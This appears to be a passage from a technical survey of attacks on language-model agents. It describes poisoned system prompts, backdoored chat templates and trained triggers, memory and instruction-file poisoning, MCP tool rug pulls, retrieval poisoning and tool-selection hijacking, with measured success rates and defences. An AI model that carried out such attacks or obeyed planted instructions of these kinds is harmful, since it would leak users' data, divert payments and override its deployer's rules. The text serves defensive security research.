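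Pham and Le summarise this as a reduction of up to 70% on the chosen questions with minimal damage elsewhere. The claim of minimal damage holds for GPT-4o mini, whose score on unrelated questions rose from 68 to 71, but not for Llama 2 13B or Qwen2.5 7B, which lost about 20 points, enough for a careful buyer to notice.

When tampering does little damage elsewhere, ordinary testing offers little protection. If one question in 10,000 triggers the altered behaviour, a test of 500 random questions has about a 5% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A deployer does better by testing questions an attacker would care about, such as those about large refunds, but has to guess what they are.

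Automatic screening also did badly, with every filter Pham and Le tried flagging fewer than 7% of their prompts. One of those filters, OpenAI's GPT-5 acting as a judge, flagged about 81% of the prompts from an older method that produces visible gibberish. Having another model rewrite the prompt left much of the attack working. In one test with Qwen2.5 7B, it also cut the score on harmless questions from 42 to about 22. Pham and Le did not test whether human readers would spot the poisoned prompts, and they covered only single exchanges.

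### Where write access comes from

An attacker who distributes a prompt through a marketplace can corrupt it before the deployer sees it. To change a prompt that is already in use, an attacker needs write access, which employees often have as part of their job. An application may also keep its prompts in a database so that staff can edit them without releasing new software. If a flaw such as SQL injection lets an outsider write to that database, the outsider can rewrite the prompt, however well the model resists prompt injection. Li and colleagues also list vulnerable third-party libraries and the interception of traffic between the developer and the model as possible routes.

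An attacker can also change the chat template that joins the system prompt to the messages, without editing the prompt itself. People who run open-weight models on their own machines usually download a single file that contains both the weights and the template. Volunteers make most of these files, rather than the original providers. Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million such files in the most common format in April 2026, according to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026).

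The attacker downloads such a file, adds a few lines to the template and publishes the result. When a chosen phrase appears in the user's message, the altered template inserts an extra system instruction before the deployer's. Otherwise, its output is identical to the original template's. In the formula for the context, the attacker changes the template T but not the system prompt s.

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families. When the phrase appeared, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. Without it, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points. The altered files passed all of Hugging Face's automatic security scans. In another demonstration, the checkout form of a mock shop triggered the template while an agent was buying goods. In all four trials, the agent sent the buyer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase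 as usual.

Defences against prompt injection did little to stop the attack, because most of them examine or mark off outside text, and the attacker's instruction arrives with the system role. In a benchmark of tool use, one defence cut the attack's success rate on Mistral 8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent could no longer complete any of its legitimate tasks.

A corrupted model is even harder to deal with. *System Prompt Hijacking via Permutation Triggers in LLM Supply Chains* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack called SHIP, in which a malicious provider trains a model to respond to a hidden trigger. A deployer who does not know about the trigger adapts the model and adds a system prompt. A user who has obtained the trigger can then make the model disregard that prompt. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025), which later reused the attack, describes a typical case in which the prompt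 restricts the model to one field, such as healthcare, and the trigger removes the restriction.

Yan and colleagues report success rates of up to 100% across eight models and say the attack withstood six defences. If the shop's agent ran on such a model, the model would receive the $100 rule unchanged, but a customer with the trigger could still get a $900 refund.

### Why obedience makes corruption worse

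SHIP makes a model disobey its system prompt, while the other attacks rely on its obedience. Defenders therefore face a trade-off, because a model that obeys its system prompt more faithfully is better protected against strangers' instructions but does more harm when somebody corrupts the prompt itself. Fogel and colleagues similarly warn that whatever makes a model dependable for its users may also make it easier to exploit through instructions those users cannot see.

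A rough calculation shows when greater obedience is worth having. Suppose that a model follows its system prompt with probability a when other text in the context conflicts with it. An injection appears in a share v of conversations, the system prompt is corrupt in a share w, and each successful attack costs the same. The expected number of successful attacks per conversation is then roughly

v(1 − a) + wa

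Raising a reduces the first term and increases the second. The change is worthwhile as long as v is greater than w, which is probably true of most public chatbots because anyone can attempt an injection but few people can edit the prompt.

If v = 0.5% and w = 0.1%, training that raises a from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces successful attacks from 1.4 to about 1.04 per thousand conversations. The corrupted prompt accounts for 64% of them before the training and 95% afterwards. Further training would barely reduce the total, so the shop would gain more from protecting the prompt.

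The experiments are mostly consistent with this argument but don't prove it. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost more accuracy with reasoning on than off, and Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, was less affected than the newer ones. Its accuracy on MATH rose slightly after poisoning, from 21.2% to between 22.6% and 26.0%, in long sessions where the instructions had the system role.

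But their comparison overstates GPT-3.5's robustness, because it gives that model's losses in percentage points and the newer models' losses in relative terms. With the contradictory instruction and separate questions, GPT-3.5's score on MATH fell from 25.8% to 12.2%, a relative loss of 53%, which is about the same as GPT-4o mini's 51%.

Pham and Le's results are mixed as well. Their prompts did more damage to GPT-4o mini than to GPT-3.5 Turbo when the goal was to cause any wrong answer. When the goal was to cause a particular false answer in free-form responses, GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse, scoring 84 for matching the attacker's answer, compared with 52.5 for GPT-4o mini. None of these studies measured how faithfully each model followed honest prompts, so their results can't separate the effect of obedience from the effects of the many other differences between models.

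A model can follow its system prompt faithfully without following it unconditionally. Li and colleagues propose training models to notice when a system prompt contradicts what the user plainly wants, and to alert the developer. A model trained this way might well flag an instruction to answer every question wrongly, but it would have no reason to flag a refund limit of $1,000, which is an ordinary rule for a shop.

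### Three failures at xAI

The clearest public examples involve Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Its instructions went wrong three times in 2025.

In February, users found a line in Grok's system prompt that told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation (Fortune, 2025). The employee apparently thought the change would help. Because xAI let users read Grok's prompts, they could point to the exact line, and the company removed it.

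The second edit, made in the early hours of 14 May, did more damage. Somebody changed the prompt so that Grok would give a specific response on a political topic, and Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions on unrelated subjects, such as business software. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI called the edit unauthorised and admitted that it had circumvented the company's review process for prompt changes. Newsday (2025) attributed the edit to an employee. xAI did not name the person or explain how the edit got past review. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without review, and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

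According to xAI, the July failure came from an update to code that Grok depended on, not from tampering. Late on 7 July, the update restored instructions that the company had retired. Grok used them for 16 hours, posting antisemitic replies and at one point calling itself "MechaHitler".

xAI then experimented with the instructions to find which lines were responsible, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) lists those it blamed. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Others asked it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. A reviewer could easily have approved the lines about tone. In a thread full of extremist posts, however, reflecting the tone meant writing more of the same.

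xAI had also changed Grok's instructions deliberately at around that time. On the morning of 8 July, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported that they now told it to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. That edit was the company's own decision, however much users disliked it, and xAI did not list it among the causes of the antisemitic replies.

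Only the February and May edits were unauthorised, so only they count as system prompt poisoning. In both cases the person responsible seems to have worked at xAI. All the explanations come from the company, which had an obvious interest in blaming a single employee or old code.

### Controls on the text, and what they miss

Most of the methods software companies use to control changes to code also work for prompts. The simplest is review, in which a second person must approve each edit. xAI had a review process in May, but someone bypassed it. A stronger safeguard is software that blocks any prompt from loading unless a second person has approved it.

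A version history stores every earlier version of the prompt and records who changed it and when. It doesn't prevent tampering by itself, but it would let the shop see that the refund limit changed on Tuesday, restore Monday's prompt and work out which refunds to check.

A hash check can detect changes made outside this process. A hash function turns a text into a short string of characters, and changing one digit of the text gives a completely different string. When the shop approves the prompt, it computes the prompt's hash. Each time the software loads the prompt, it computes the hash again and stops if the hashes don't match. The check fails if the shop keeps the approved hash in the same database as the prompt, because an intruder who can rewrite the prompt can also replace the hash.

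Digital signatures make tampering harder. The person who approves the prompt signs it with a private key, and the software verifies the signature with a matching public key. An intruder without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for an altered prompt. The technique dates back to at least 1996, when Microsoft announced its system for signing programs, according to *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025).

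Li and colleagues suggest verifying a signature or checksum before deploying an application. Other proposals apply this idea to separate parts of a context. *A2AS* (2025) would give each prompt a hash and let engineers reject any prompt that fails the check, and *Prompt Fencing* (2025) would attach signatures to the components of a prompt.

*Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (2026) explains that a valid signature is evidence that nobody has modified the text since it was signed, and that the signer controlled the private key at the time. It does not show that the text is safe. The seller of a poisoned marketplace prompt can honestly sign it as its author, and an employee with signing rights could have signed the February edit to Grok's prompt.

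Signature checks can also accept outdated prompts. xAI had presumably approved Grok's retired instructions when it first used them, and if it had signed them then, the signature would still have been valid in July. To catch an error like that, the software has to check that a prompt is current as well as genuine.

A check also protects only the text it covers, and only when it runs. If the shop verifies its prompt only when the application starts, it will miss a change made an hour later. Verifying the prompt does not reveal an altered chat template, so the shop also needs to compare the template with the one the model's provider released. Comparing the weights in the same way would expose tampering by someone who redistributed the model, but not SHIP, where the provider's own release contains the trigger.

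Publishing the system prompt lets people outside the company check it. Outside scrutiny worked in February, when users found the offending line before xAI had dealt with it. Publication helps only if the published text matches what the model receives, and it did not prevent the July failure, although xAI had posted its prompts on GitHub by then (The Decoder, 2025).

All these controls suit a text that changes rarely, and only when somebody decides to change it. They are less suited to an agent's memory, which changes as the agent works, usually without anyone approving the new version.

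## Untrusted text that becomes a standing instruction

Untrusted text that an agent saves to its memory can later become one of the agent's own rules. Suppose the online shop's agent reads in a supplier's manual that trade customers get refunds of up to $1,000, and saves this in its notes. The sentence is data in that session, but it looks like shop policy when the software loads the notes a month later.

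Promotion, as used here, happens when text enters a system as data and later returns with the authority of a rule. The text can return through the agent's memory, a project's instruction file, a skill (a saved procedure that the agent reuses) or a tool's description. Memory poisoning means planting text in an agent's stored memory or instruction files so that later sessions load it. Unlike someone who tampers with the system prompt, the attacker usually needs no write access, because the agent saves the text itself.

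### From exposure to effect

The attack has four steps. The agent reads the attacker's text (exposure), the agent or its software saves some of it (write), a later session loads it into the context (reload), and the model acts on it (effect). In the notation for the context, the text moves from the tool results d of one session to the memory m, or even the system prompt s, of another. After exposure, the chance of harm is

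P(write) × P(reload | write) × P(effect | reload)

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured each factor on six models. They planted text in documents to make an assistant record a false preference of its user, such as where to upload exported files. When a separate program managed the memory, it stored 5.5% of the false memories meant to change an agent's actions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the assistant, and 82.5% with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The later steps varied much less. For requests on a related subject, the system reloaded 94 to 98% of the stored memories, and the models acted on 60 to 89% of those. Multiplied together, these rates mean the whole attack succeeded about 3% of the time for Sonnet (0.055 × 0.94 × 0.60), compared with 66% for the most vulnerable model. For requests on an unrelated subject, it succeeded at most 5% of the time.

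Planted text can cause harm long after an agent stores it. In Motwani's tests in *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026), the request that depended on a planted item came between one and forty sessions after the agent had read it. Forty sessions take eight weeks for an agent that runs one each working day. Someone who inspects only the first conversation, which contains the suspicious document, or only the last, which contains the wrong payment, can't connect the two. Most earlier benchmarks covered only a single session, as *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) points out, so they could not detect the connection either.

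The later conversation may look normal. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng et al., 2026) gives the example of an imported note that names a different company as the recipient of a travel reimbursement. After the note is removed, the agent still has the rule, and its next expense summary is complete and tidy but names the wrong recipient. Across four combinations of agent and model, agents that had retained a rule from outside content followed it in 59 to 76% of later sessions. On average, in 56% of sessions the agent followed the planted rule, finished the task and showed no anomaly that the evaluators could identify.

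Those rates apply only to cases in which the agent had saved the rule, and the test made saving likely. The first task asked the agent to adopt a working convention, and if it saved nothing, it got a second request. The models tested, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are also well behind today's best. In a separate experiment without the second request, four unrelated sessions between exposure and test reduced the share of retained rules that GPT-5 followed from 70% to 60%, so the delay gave little protection.

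### Files that a later session trusts

Agents treat some text as instructions because of where it is stored. Coding agents look for instruction files, often named AGENTS.md, in the folder where they are working, and treat the contents as directions from the developer. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by the company Forever Security, which found such a file in a customer's Downloads folder. The file told the agent to install a software package known to be malicious. Forever Security stopped the agent before any code ran, but could not work out how the file had got there. In the company's own tests, similar files took control of both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. This attack doesn't require the model to save anything to memory, because a file can become a standing instruction just by being downloaded to a folder where the agent works.

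Cisco's security researchers found a more direct way to alter Claude Code's memory. The agent kept notes in files named MEMORY.md, and the version they tested loaded the first 200 lines of these files into the system prompt. The attack began when a user asked the agent to set up a code project from an untrusted source. The agent offered to install the packages the project required, the user agreed, and a script in one of them rewrote the memory files of every project on the machine. The script also changed the user's settings so that automatic memory would be turned back on if the user had disabled it.

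When the researchers then asked where to store a secret access key, the agent recommended putting it in a source file that the user would share with others, and gave no warning. An uncompromised assistant would probably advise against this.

In version 2.1.50 of Claude Code, Anthropic stopped putting user memories into the system prompt. Cisco says this greatly reduces the problem because the files no longer have the authority they had there. But the change affects only the reload step. Anthropic told the researchers that it fully trusts the machine's user, including any script running under the user's account, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. A script with those permissions could already do a lot of damage without touching the memory. The memory added persistence and a way to spread bad advice into code that other people would use.

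Check Point's *Prompt Adware* (November 2026) named a commercial use of the same weakness. Drimel (2026), in *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk*, describes the case behind it, a bundle called Haiou that is designed to jailbreak Codex. Haiou also rewrites the agent's global instructions, which apply to all its work, so that the agent responds to an ordinary greeting by advertising a particular company's gateway to AI models. Check Point has no evidence that the gateway is malicious and did not see Haiou steal any data. Haiou's developer had apparently experimented with Claude Code too, but in Check Point's tests Claude Code detected the injection and did not follow it.

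People who install Haiou want someone else's text to change their agent's behaviour, but they have agreed to a jailbreak, not to the advertisement that comes with it. An advertisement is easy to notice, but a line in the same file that made the agent favour one supplier's products in its technical advice would be much harder to spot.

### Tool descriptions that change after approval

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets each tool's server supply a description of what the tool does. The software places this description in the context, and the model relies on it to decide how to use the tool. Users typically approve a tool once. *mcp tool poisoning* (2025) explains how an attacker could publish a helpful tool, wait for people to adopt it, and add instructions to the description weeks later. Security researchers call this a rug pull.

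The security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated such an attack in April 2025. According to PolicyLayer, a vendor of security products, Invariant Labs' server first offered a harmless tool that returned a fact of the day. At the second launch, the server sent a different description that directed the agent to forward the user's WhatsApp history through a separate, legitimate WhatsApp tool. The researchers used the code editor Cursor, but the attack would work against any program that remembers an approval without checking whether the description has changed. The demonstration had no real victims.

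Models tested on MCPTox, an August 2025 benchmark built on 353 real tools, rarely resisted poisoned descriptions. Waxell's *MCP Rug Pull Attack* reports that attacks on OpenAI's o1-mini succeeded 72.8% of the time, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused more often than any other model tested, did so in under 3% of cases. Both models are now long out of date.

The obvious remedy is to store a hash of the approved description and ask the user again when it changes. Cursor adopted a similar rule after researchers found a related flaw, and any change to its MCP configuration, even an added space, now requires new approval, according to Vexlint's *Prompt Injection*. But the description comes from the server, which can change it without changing the configuration on the user's machine. Checking the description itself would close that gap, but users would have to approve every corrected typo,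 and after many harmless edits they are unlikely to read the next one closely. Investigators may also have little evidence afterwards, because the change happens inside the user's program and most such programs keep no record of it, according to trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description*.

### Comparing the ways into memory

An agent can write to its memory by four routes: something tells it to, its system prompt contains a general policy of saving useful information, its context is full and the software has to condense it, or it has finished a task and saves the procedure as a skill. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks on all four routes, using 3,240 test cases and two agent programs, OpenClaw and HERMES. In the table, "written" is the share of attempts in which the planted instruction reached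 the memory, and "later effect" is the share of those written entries that influenced a later session.

| What the attack exploits | OpenClaw, written | OpenClaw, later effect | HERMES, written | HERMES, later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A direct request to save something | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| A request that takes effect when the user says something like "yes" | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
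| Repetition, which makes text survive condensing | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| A false fact that fits the saving policy | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| An invented record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| A task that the agent turns into a skill | not supported | not supported | 58% | 62% |

Multiplying the two rates gives the overall chance, which is about 9% on OpenClaw and 70% on HERMES for the request triggered by the user's "yes". Both programs ran the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the difference comes from the software and its prompts. HERMES saves more freely, and it copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session. OpenClaw's memory enters the context only if the agent searches it. A different model might give quite different rates. Also, for e-mail and web pages, the researchers supplied the hostile text in a labelled block instead of having the agent fetch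 it.

Skills carry a further risk because HERMES revises them after use. Dash and colleagues warn that HERMES counts every step that ran without an error as validated, so later revisions may build on a harmful step and make it harder to remove.

An attack's success also depends on which program decides what to save. Pulipaka and colleagues got 91.5% of their action-related memories saved when GPT-5.5 managed its own memory, compared with 46.5% when a separate program read the conversation and chose what to keep. Of 25 attacks that had succeeded in the tests, 24 also worked on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude.

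Getting hostile text into an agent's memory is often easier than getting it to affect later tasks. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) added one hostile text to one tool result and followed it through five memory systems as an agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna carried out a series of tasks. Four of the systems stored at least part of the text in about 98% of runs. The fifth, Mem0, which extracts separate facts from each session, stored it in 61%. The text then affected at least one later task in 15 to 46% of runs, depending on the system. When the researchers had another model refine the text for each system, this rose to 30 to 71%.

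The hostile text also multiplied, because when an agent acts on a planted instruction, the memory system saves a record of that action too. With the refined texts, such copies appeared in 63% of the cases in which a system called A-MEM reloaded any hostile material. Deleting the original entry would not have removed them.

### Whose instruction is it?

Suppose an employee of the shop finds a web page with advice on handling angry customers and asks the agent to remember it. Outside text should have as much authority as the user grants it, so the saved advice counts as the employee's instruction. This applies only to text the employee saw, not to a hidden line at the foot of the page. The advice also has no more authority than the employee does. An employee who isn't allowed to change the refund limit can't change it by saving a page that recommends a higher one.

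The attack triggered by "yes" exploits the first of these limits. The agent saves something after the user says yes, but the user was agreeing to something else. A careful agent would therefore show the user the exact text before saving it and say how it intends to use it.

User confirmation can also go wrong. Motwani tested a system that asks the user to confirm a detail from an outside document before the agent acts on it. Once approved, the detail is stored as the user's own statement, which never expires and outranks anything else in memory. That is sensible if the user has checked the detail, but if they clicked without looking, the system protects the attacker's bank account number as though the user had typed it. Motwani also notes that users may answer a question by reading the planted value back from the e-mail that contained it.

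An agent may also summarise a hostile document into its own notes without being asked to remember anything. The agent has no authority to make shop policy, so its note should have no more authority than the document it came from. In practice the note often has more, because summarising removes the signs of where a statement came from and how doubtful it was. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) tested this with a remark that someone was "reportedly an admin". Each of four models used to extract facts for Mem0 dropped the "reportedly" in at least four cases out of five, leaving notes that an agent could not recognise as hearsay.

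Summaries of long coding sessions can even attribute a stranger's words to the user. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) planted a false approval in material that a coding agent would read, then had the agent's software condense the conversation. Five programs first convert the conversation into plain text, so the labels showing who wrote each message become ordinary text. Their summaries attributed the approval to the user in 87 to 100% of trials. This never happened in four other programs, which keep each message's role in a separate field. In a live test of pi, one of the vulnerable programs, the agent ran the attacker's command about half the time, and never when the approval was absent.

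A prompt telling the summarising model to beware of injections stopped only 13 to 25% of these false attributions. A check in ordinary code caught 77% of them and wrongly relabelled 2% of legitimate content. It compares every statement that the summary attributes to the user with the messages the user really sent, which the program still holds. Keeping the roles separate from the start is simpler and worked every time.

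### Labels, confirmations and expiry dates

Filters that look for injected commands are a poor defence for memory, because a false fact doesn't have to contain a command. PromptArmor, the best of the four filters Dash and colleagues tried, detected 84% of attacks with telltale wording but only 42.5% of those that read like ordinary information. Stricter prompts are also unreliable. Pulipaka and colleagues optimised a prompt to resist the attack, and it held the attack's success rate on Kimi K2.6 to 6%. When they adapted the attack to that prompt, the rate rose to 65%.

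A provenance label records where a memory came from, regardless of its content. The software can show the label to the model and let it decide whether to act on the memory, or it can enforce the label by refusing to let an untrusted memory trigger an action. Motwani compared these options in a simulated back office, where the planted items were meant to divert payments or reports to the wrong address. The table gives the percentage of items that caused a wrong action.

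| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

For four of the models, the label alone was nearly enough to stop the planted texts. A deployer can't count on this, since the next version of a model may treat labels differently. The planted texts were also simple and did not adapt to the defence, so a determined attacker would probably do better against labels that the software displays but does not enforce.

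Labels work only if they survive every step. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) found that filtering memories is too late once a summary has erased their source. *MemLineage* (2026) attaches the label to the memory entry so that the label outlasts the session. The label must also stay with text that passes through tools the agent trusts. In a small synthetic test in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), an attack routed through a trusted tool succeeded every time if the text took on the tool's good reputation, and never if it kept its original label. The same defence also rejected a true correction from a low-rated source.

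When entries are merged, the cautious rule is to give the result the lowest trust level of anything in it, but then one planted note can lower the trust level of what the user said. Motwani reports that *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) found that this rule cut task success to about 5%. In Motwani's own test, the rule made careful models ask users again for details they had already supplied, and keeping trusted and untrusted entries separate solved the problem.

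Enforcement interrupts users even when nobody is attacking. In Motwani's test, the share of requests that the agent completed correctly without involving the user fell from between 89 and 100%, depending on the model, to 86% for every model. The agent needed one exchange with the user before it could act on each genuine fact from outside, such as a supplier's new account number. Fifteen of the 105 requests relied on such a fact for the first time, which accounts for the remaining 14%. A business whose suppliers rarely change would need far fewer of these exchanges.

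These exchanges depend on the user's attention. When Motwani's simulated user approved half of the bad requests for confirmation, attacks on Llama 4 Maverick succeeded 15% of the time, three times the rate for a user who approved one in ten. Real users may also become more careless as requests pile up (approval fatigue), which a fixed probability doesn't capture. Asking before every write would make this worse, because Llama saved something from every document that contained a relevant detail, hostile or genuine. Its user would have faced a question about each one, mostly without knowing whether the detail would ever matter. Asking just before a payment means fewer questions, and the user can see what is at stake.

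Another proposal is to separate remembered facts from remembered rules and to accept rules only from people entitled to set them. This would have stopped the supplier's manual from raising the refund limit, but it would not stop most of the attacks in Motwani's test. Without any defence, Claude Sonnet 5.5 never carried out a planted standing instruction, but it used a planted value in 86% of cases where the user had not supplied one. A planted bank account number would count as a fact, so the restriction on rules would not block it, even though it determines where the money goes.

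Expiry dates limit how long a planted entry can stay stored. Motwani's system deleted untrusted entries after twenty sessions, which also removed some genuine facts before anyone needed them. The copies that Yang and colleagues observed could make expiry ineffective if each one got a new date, so a copy must keep its source's date.

Labels are most clearly useful after an attack is discovered. When Motwani withdrew every document that had carried a planted item, the systems without labels still held 67 to 93% of the planted items they had saved, because the agent's notes did not record which document they came from. The systems with labels kept none. But the labels applied to whole sessions, so removing the notes from a session with a hostile document would also have deleted anything true the agent had noted in that session.

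## Manipulating which rules and tools are retrieved

Like a planted memory, a rule in a searchable store has no effect until software loads it into the context, so an attacker who can influence the search can influence which rules the model receives. In retrieval poisoning, the attacker adds entries to the store so that the retriever selects them. In displacement, the attacker pushes a legitimate rule or tool out of the top-k (the k entries most similar to the query) without deleting it.

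### Getting selected and changing the output

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions that a planted text p must meet to change the answer to a query q:

- Retrieval condition: p is in R_k(q), so at most k − 1 other entries score higher for the query.
- Generation condition: when the model answers from p, it gives the answer the attacker wants.

An attack's chance of success is the probability that the attacker's text is retrieved multiplied by the probability that it has the intended effect once retrieved. A copy of the customer's question would score very high in retrieval but give the model nothing to act on. A persuasive false rule about refunds won't be retrieved when a customer asks about delivery times.

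Displacement only has to meet the retrieval condition. Suppose the online shop moves its $100 refund limit from the system prompt to the store, and its software retrieves three entries for each complaint (k = 3). A customer demands $900 for a damaged coffee machine, and the entries score as follows:

| Entry | Similarity to the query | Retrieved before the attack | Retrieved after |
|---|---|---|---|
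| How to process a return | 0.82 | Yes | Yes |
| Deadlines for damaged goods | 0.79 | Yes | Yes |
| Note on packaging for coffee machines (planted) | 0.77 | Not in the store | Yes |
| Refund limit of $100 | 0.74 | Yes | No |

The agent now handles the complaint without the refund limit in its context. A filter for injected instructions would not detect the attack, because the planted note contains no command. The note also doesn't contradict the limit, and it may be true. A hash check on the limit would not detect the attack either, because the stored text is unchanged.

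If a system retrieves the top k entries and a rule ranks in position r for a query, an attacker needs k − r + 1 entries that outscore the rule to displace it. That is one entry here (3 − 3 + 1), and it would be eight if the shop retrieved ten. Retrieving more entries makes displacement harder, but the attacker needs only one more entry for each extra one retrieved.

### From five planted texts to one

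Most research on retrieval poisoning concerns facts, not rules. It tests retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers questions from retrieved texts. In Zou and colleagues' PoisonedRAG attack, the attacker picks a question and a false answer, for example that Tim Cook runs OpenAI. The attacker can add texts to the database but cannot read it or query the model. Each planted text has one part designed to get it retrieved for the question and another designed to make the model give the false answer.

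With five planted texts per question, PoisonedRAG succeeded about 90% of the time in databases of millions of texts. The models tested, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now several generations old. The test also favored the attacker. As Korn (2026) notes in *Architecture Matters*, when a system retrieves five texts and all five are false, the model has no conflicting evidence. In that case, the experiment shows only that the model relies on the texts it receives.

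*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents CorruptRAG, a successor to *PoisonedRAG* with a stricter limit: the attacker may plant only one text per question. Korn tried a version of it on four systems built around GPT-5 mini, using 921 questions. The planted text claimed that sources giving the correct answer were out of date. For comparison, Korn also planted a false passage without this claim. The table covers questions that each system answered correctly without an attack and for which it retrieved the planted text.

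| System | Ordinary false passage | CorruptRAG |
|---|---|---|
| One search, ten passages | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agent that can search repeatedly | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Debate among ten agents, with one passage each | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Program that works through about 2,600 passages | 16.1% | 24.4% |

Retrieving the false text and answering from it contribute separately to an attack's success. The single-search system retrieved the ordinary false passage for about 61.5% of questions and gave its false answer in about half of those cases, for an overall success rate of roughly 30%. It retrieved the CorruptRAG text almost every time and also gave that text's false answer more often once it was retrieved.

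All four systems used the same model, so the large differences between them come from the design of the software. Korn can't tell whether the last system did best because it compared passages more carefully or because one false passage among 2,600 has little effect. The debating agents failed to answer 41.4% of questions even without an attack, though Korn's version differed from the original design. The attacks were not adapted to any of these systems, and GPT-5 mini is more than a year old.

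Many commercial systems also have a reranker, a second model that reads the query together with each candidate text and re-sorts the candidates. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* that rerankers trained only on honest documents unexpectedly protected against attacks. On Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 72.6% to between 32% and 35%, depending on the reranker. The success rate of one version of CorruptRAG fell from 85.8% to between 3% and 7%.

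Yang, Liang and colleagues then designed an attack for systems with a reranker. They report that it works well even with a single document, and it changes only about 1% of the planted text. The strongest version requires a copy of the reranker, which an attacker can realistically get when a company uses a public one.

### A planted rule in a small rulebook

A model often has no source for a rule other than the retrieved text. GPT-5 mini may have learned who runs OpenAI during training, but it could not have learned one shop's refund limit. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) tests retrieval poisoning on a store of rules. In its simulation, a language model directs three drones, two ground vehicles and a robot that guard the gates of a military site. The store holds 60 rules about workflow, engagement and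 the units' capabilities, and the software retrieves three for each command.

The attacker can add rules but cannot change existing ones. They know which embedding model the system uses, but not what commands the operators will give. The researchers therefore made their rule, which sent every unit to the north gate, resemble the whole range of likely commands.

That one rule reached the context for 17 of 20 commands. For the command to secure all the gates, it scored 0.844, while a genuine rule to keep at least one unit at each gate scored 0.832. When the attacker planted five rules, they filled an average of 2.65 of the three places, leaving about one genuine rule for every three commands.

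Solanki and colleagues describe this as corrupting the system's decisions, but they counted an attack as successful whenever a planted rule was in the context. They did not measure how often the units left a gate unguarded. The difference matters because, in Korn's results, a false passage that reached the context changed anywhere from 15% to 82% of answers. A capable model might detect that sending every unit to one gate conflicts with the rule about covering all the gates, but it could not do so if planted rules had displaced that rule.

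The attack also assumes write access to a military rulebook, which would probably be the hardest thing to get. Solanki and colleagues suggest that an attacker might get this access through an untrusted operator or a compromised supplier. Getting it would be easier in many commercial systems, particularly where the store also holds suppliers' manuals and customers' tickets.

### Planted tools

An agent with access to thousands of tools can't fit all their descriptions into its context. Software therefore retrieves a few whose descriptions are similar to the request, and the model chooses among them. Many catalogues let anyone publish a tool, so an attacker often needs no special access to add one.

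Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, present ToolHijacker, which adds one malicious tool to a catalogue. The attacker cannot see the catalogue or query the target system, and instead prepares the tool's description on an imitation of it. One part of the description helps the tool get retrieved, and another persuades the model to choose it. The researchers tested the parts separately on one task with GPT-4o:

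| Description | Tool retrieved | Tool chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval part only | 100% | 5% |
| Persuasion part only | 65% | 63% |
| Both parts | 100% | 99% |

Across seven tasks, GPT-4o chose the malicious tool for 96% of requests when the catalogue had 199 legitimate tools, and for 85% when it had 9,650. The other seven models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, and none was newer than 2024. Claude 3 Haiku was the most resistant but still chose the malicious tool at least 70% of the time. SecAlign and StruQ, which train models to ignore injected instructions, did not stop the attack.

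A tool's description can persuade an agent to choose the tool without containing an instruction. *Attractive Metadata Attack* (August 2025) refines a tool's name, description and list of parameters until agents prefer it, while making them all read like ordinary documentation. It reports success rates of 81% to 95% across ten scenarios and four agents. The models it tested are now more than a year old.

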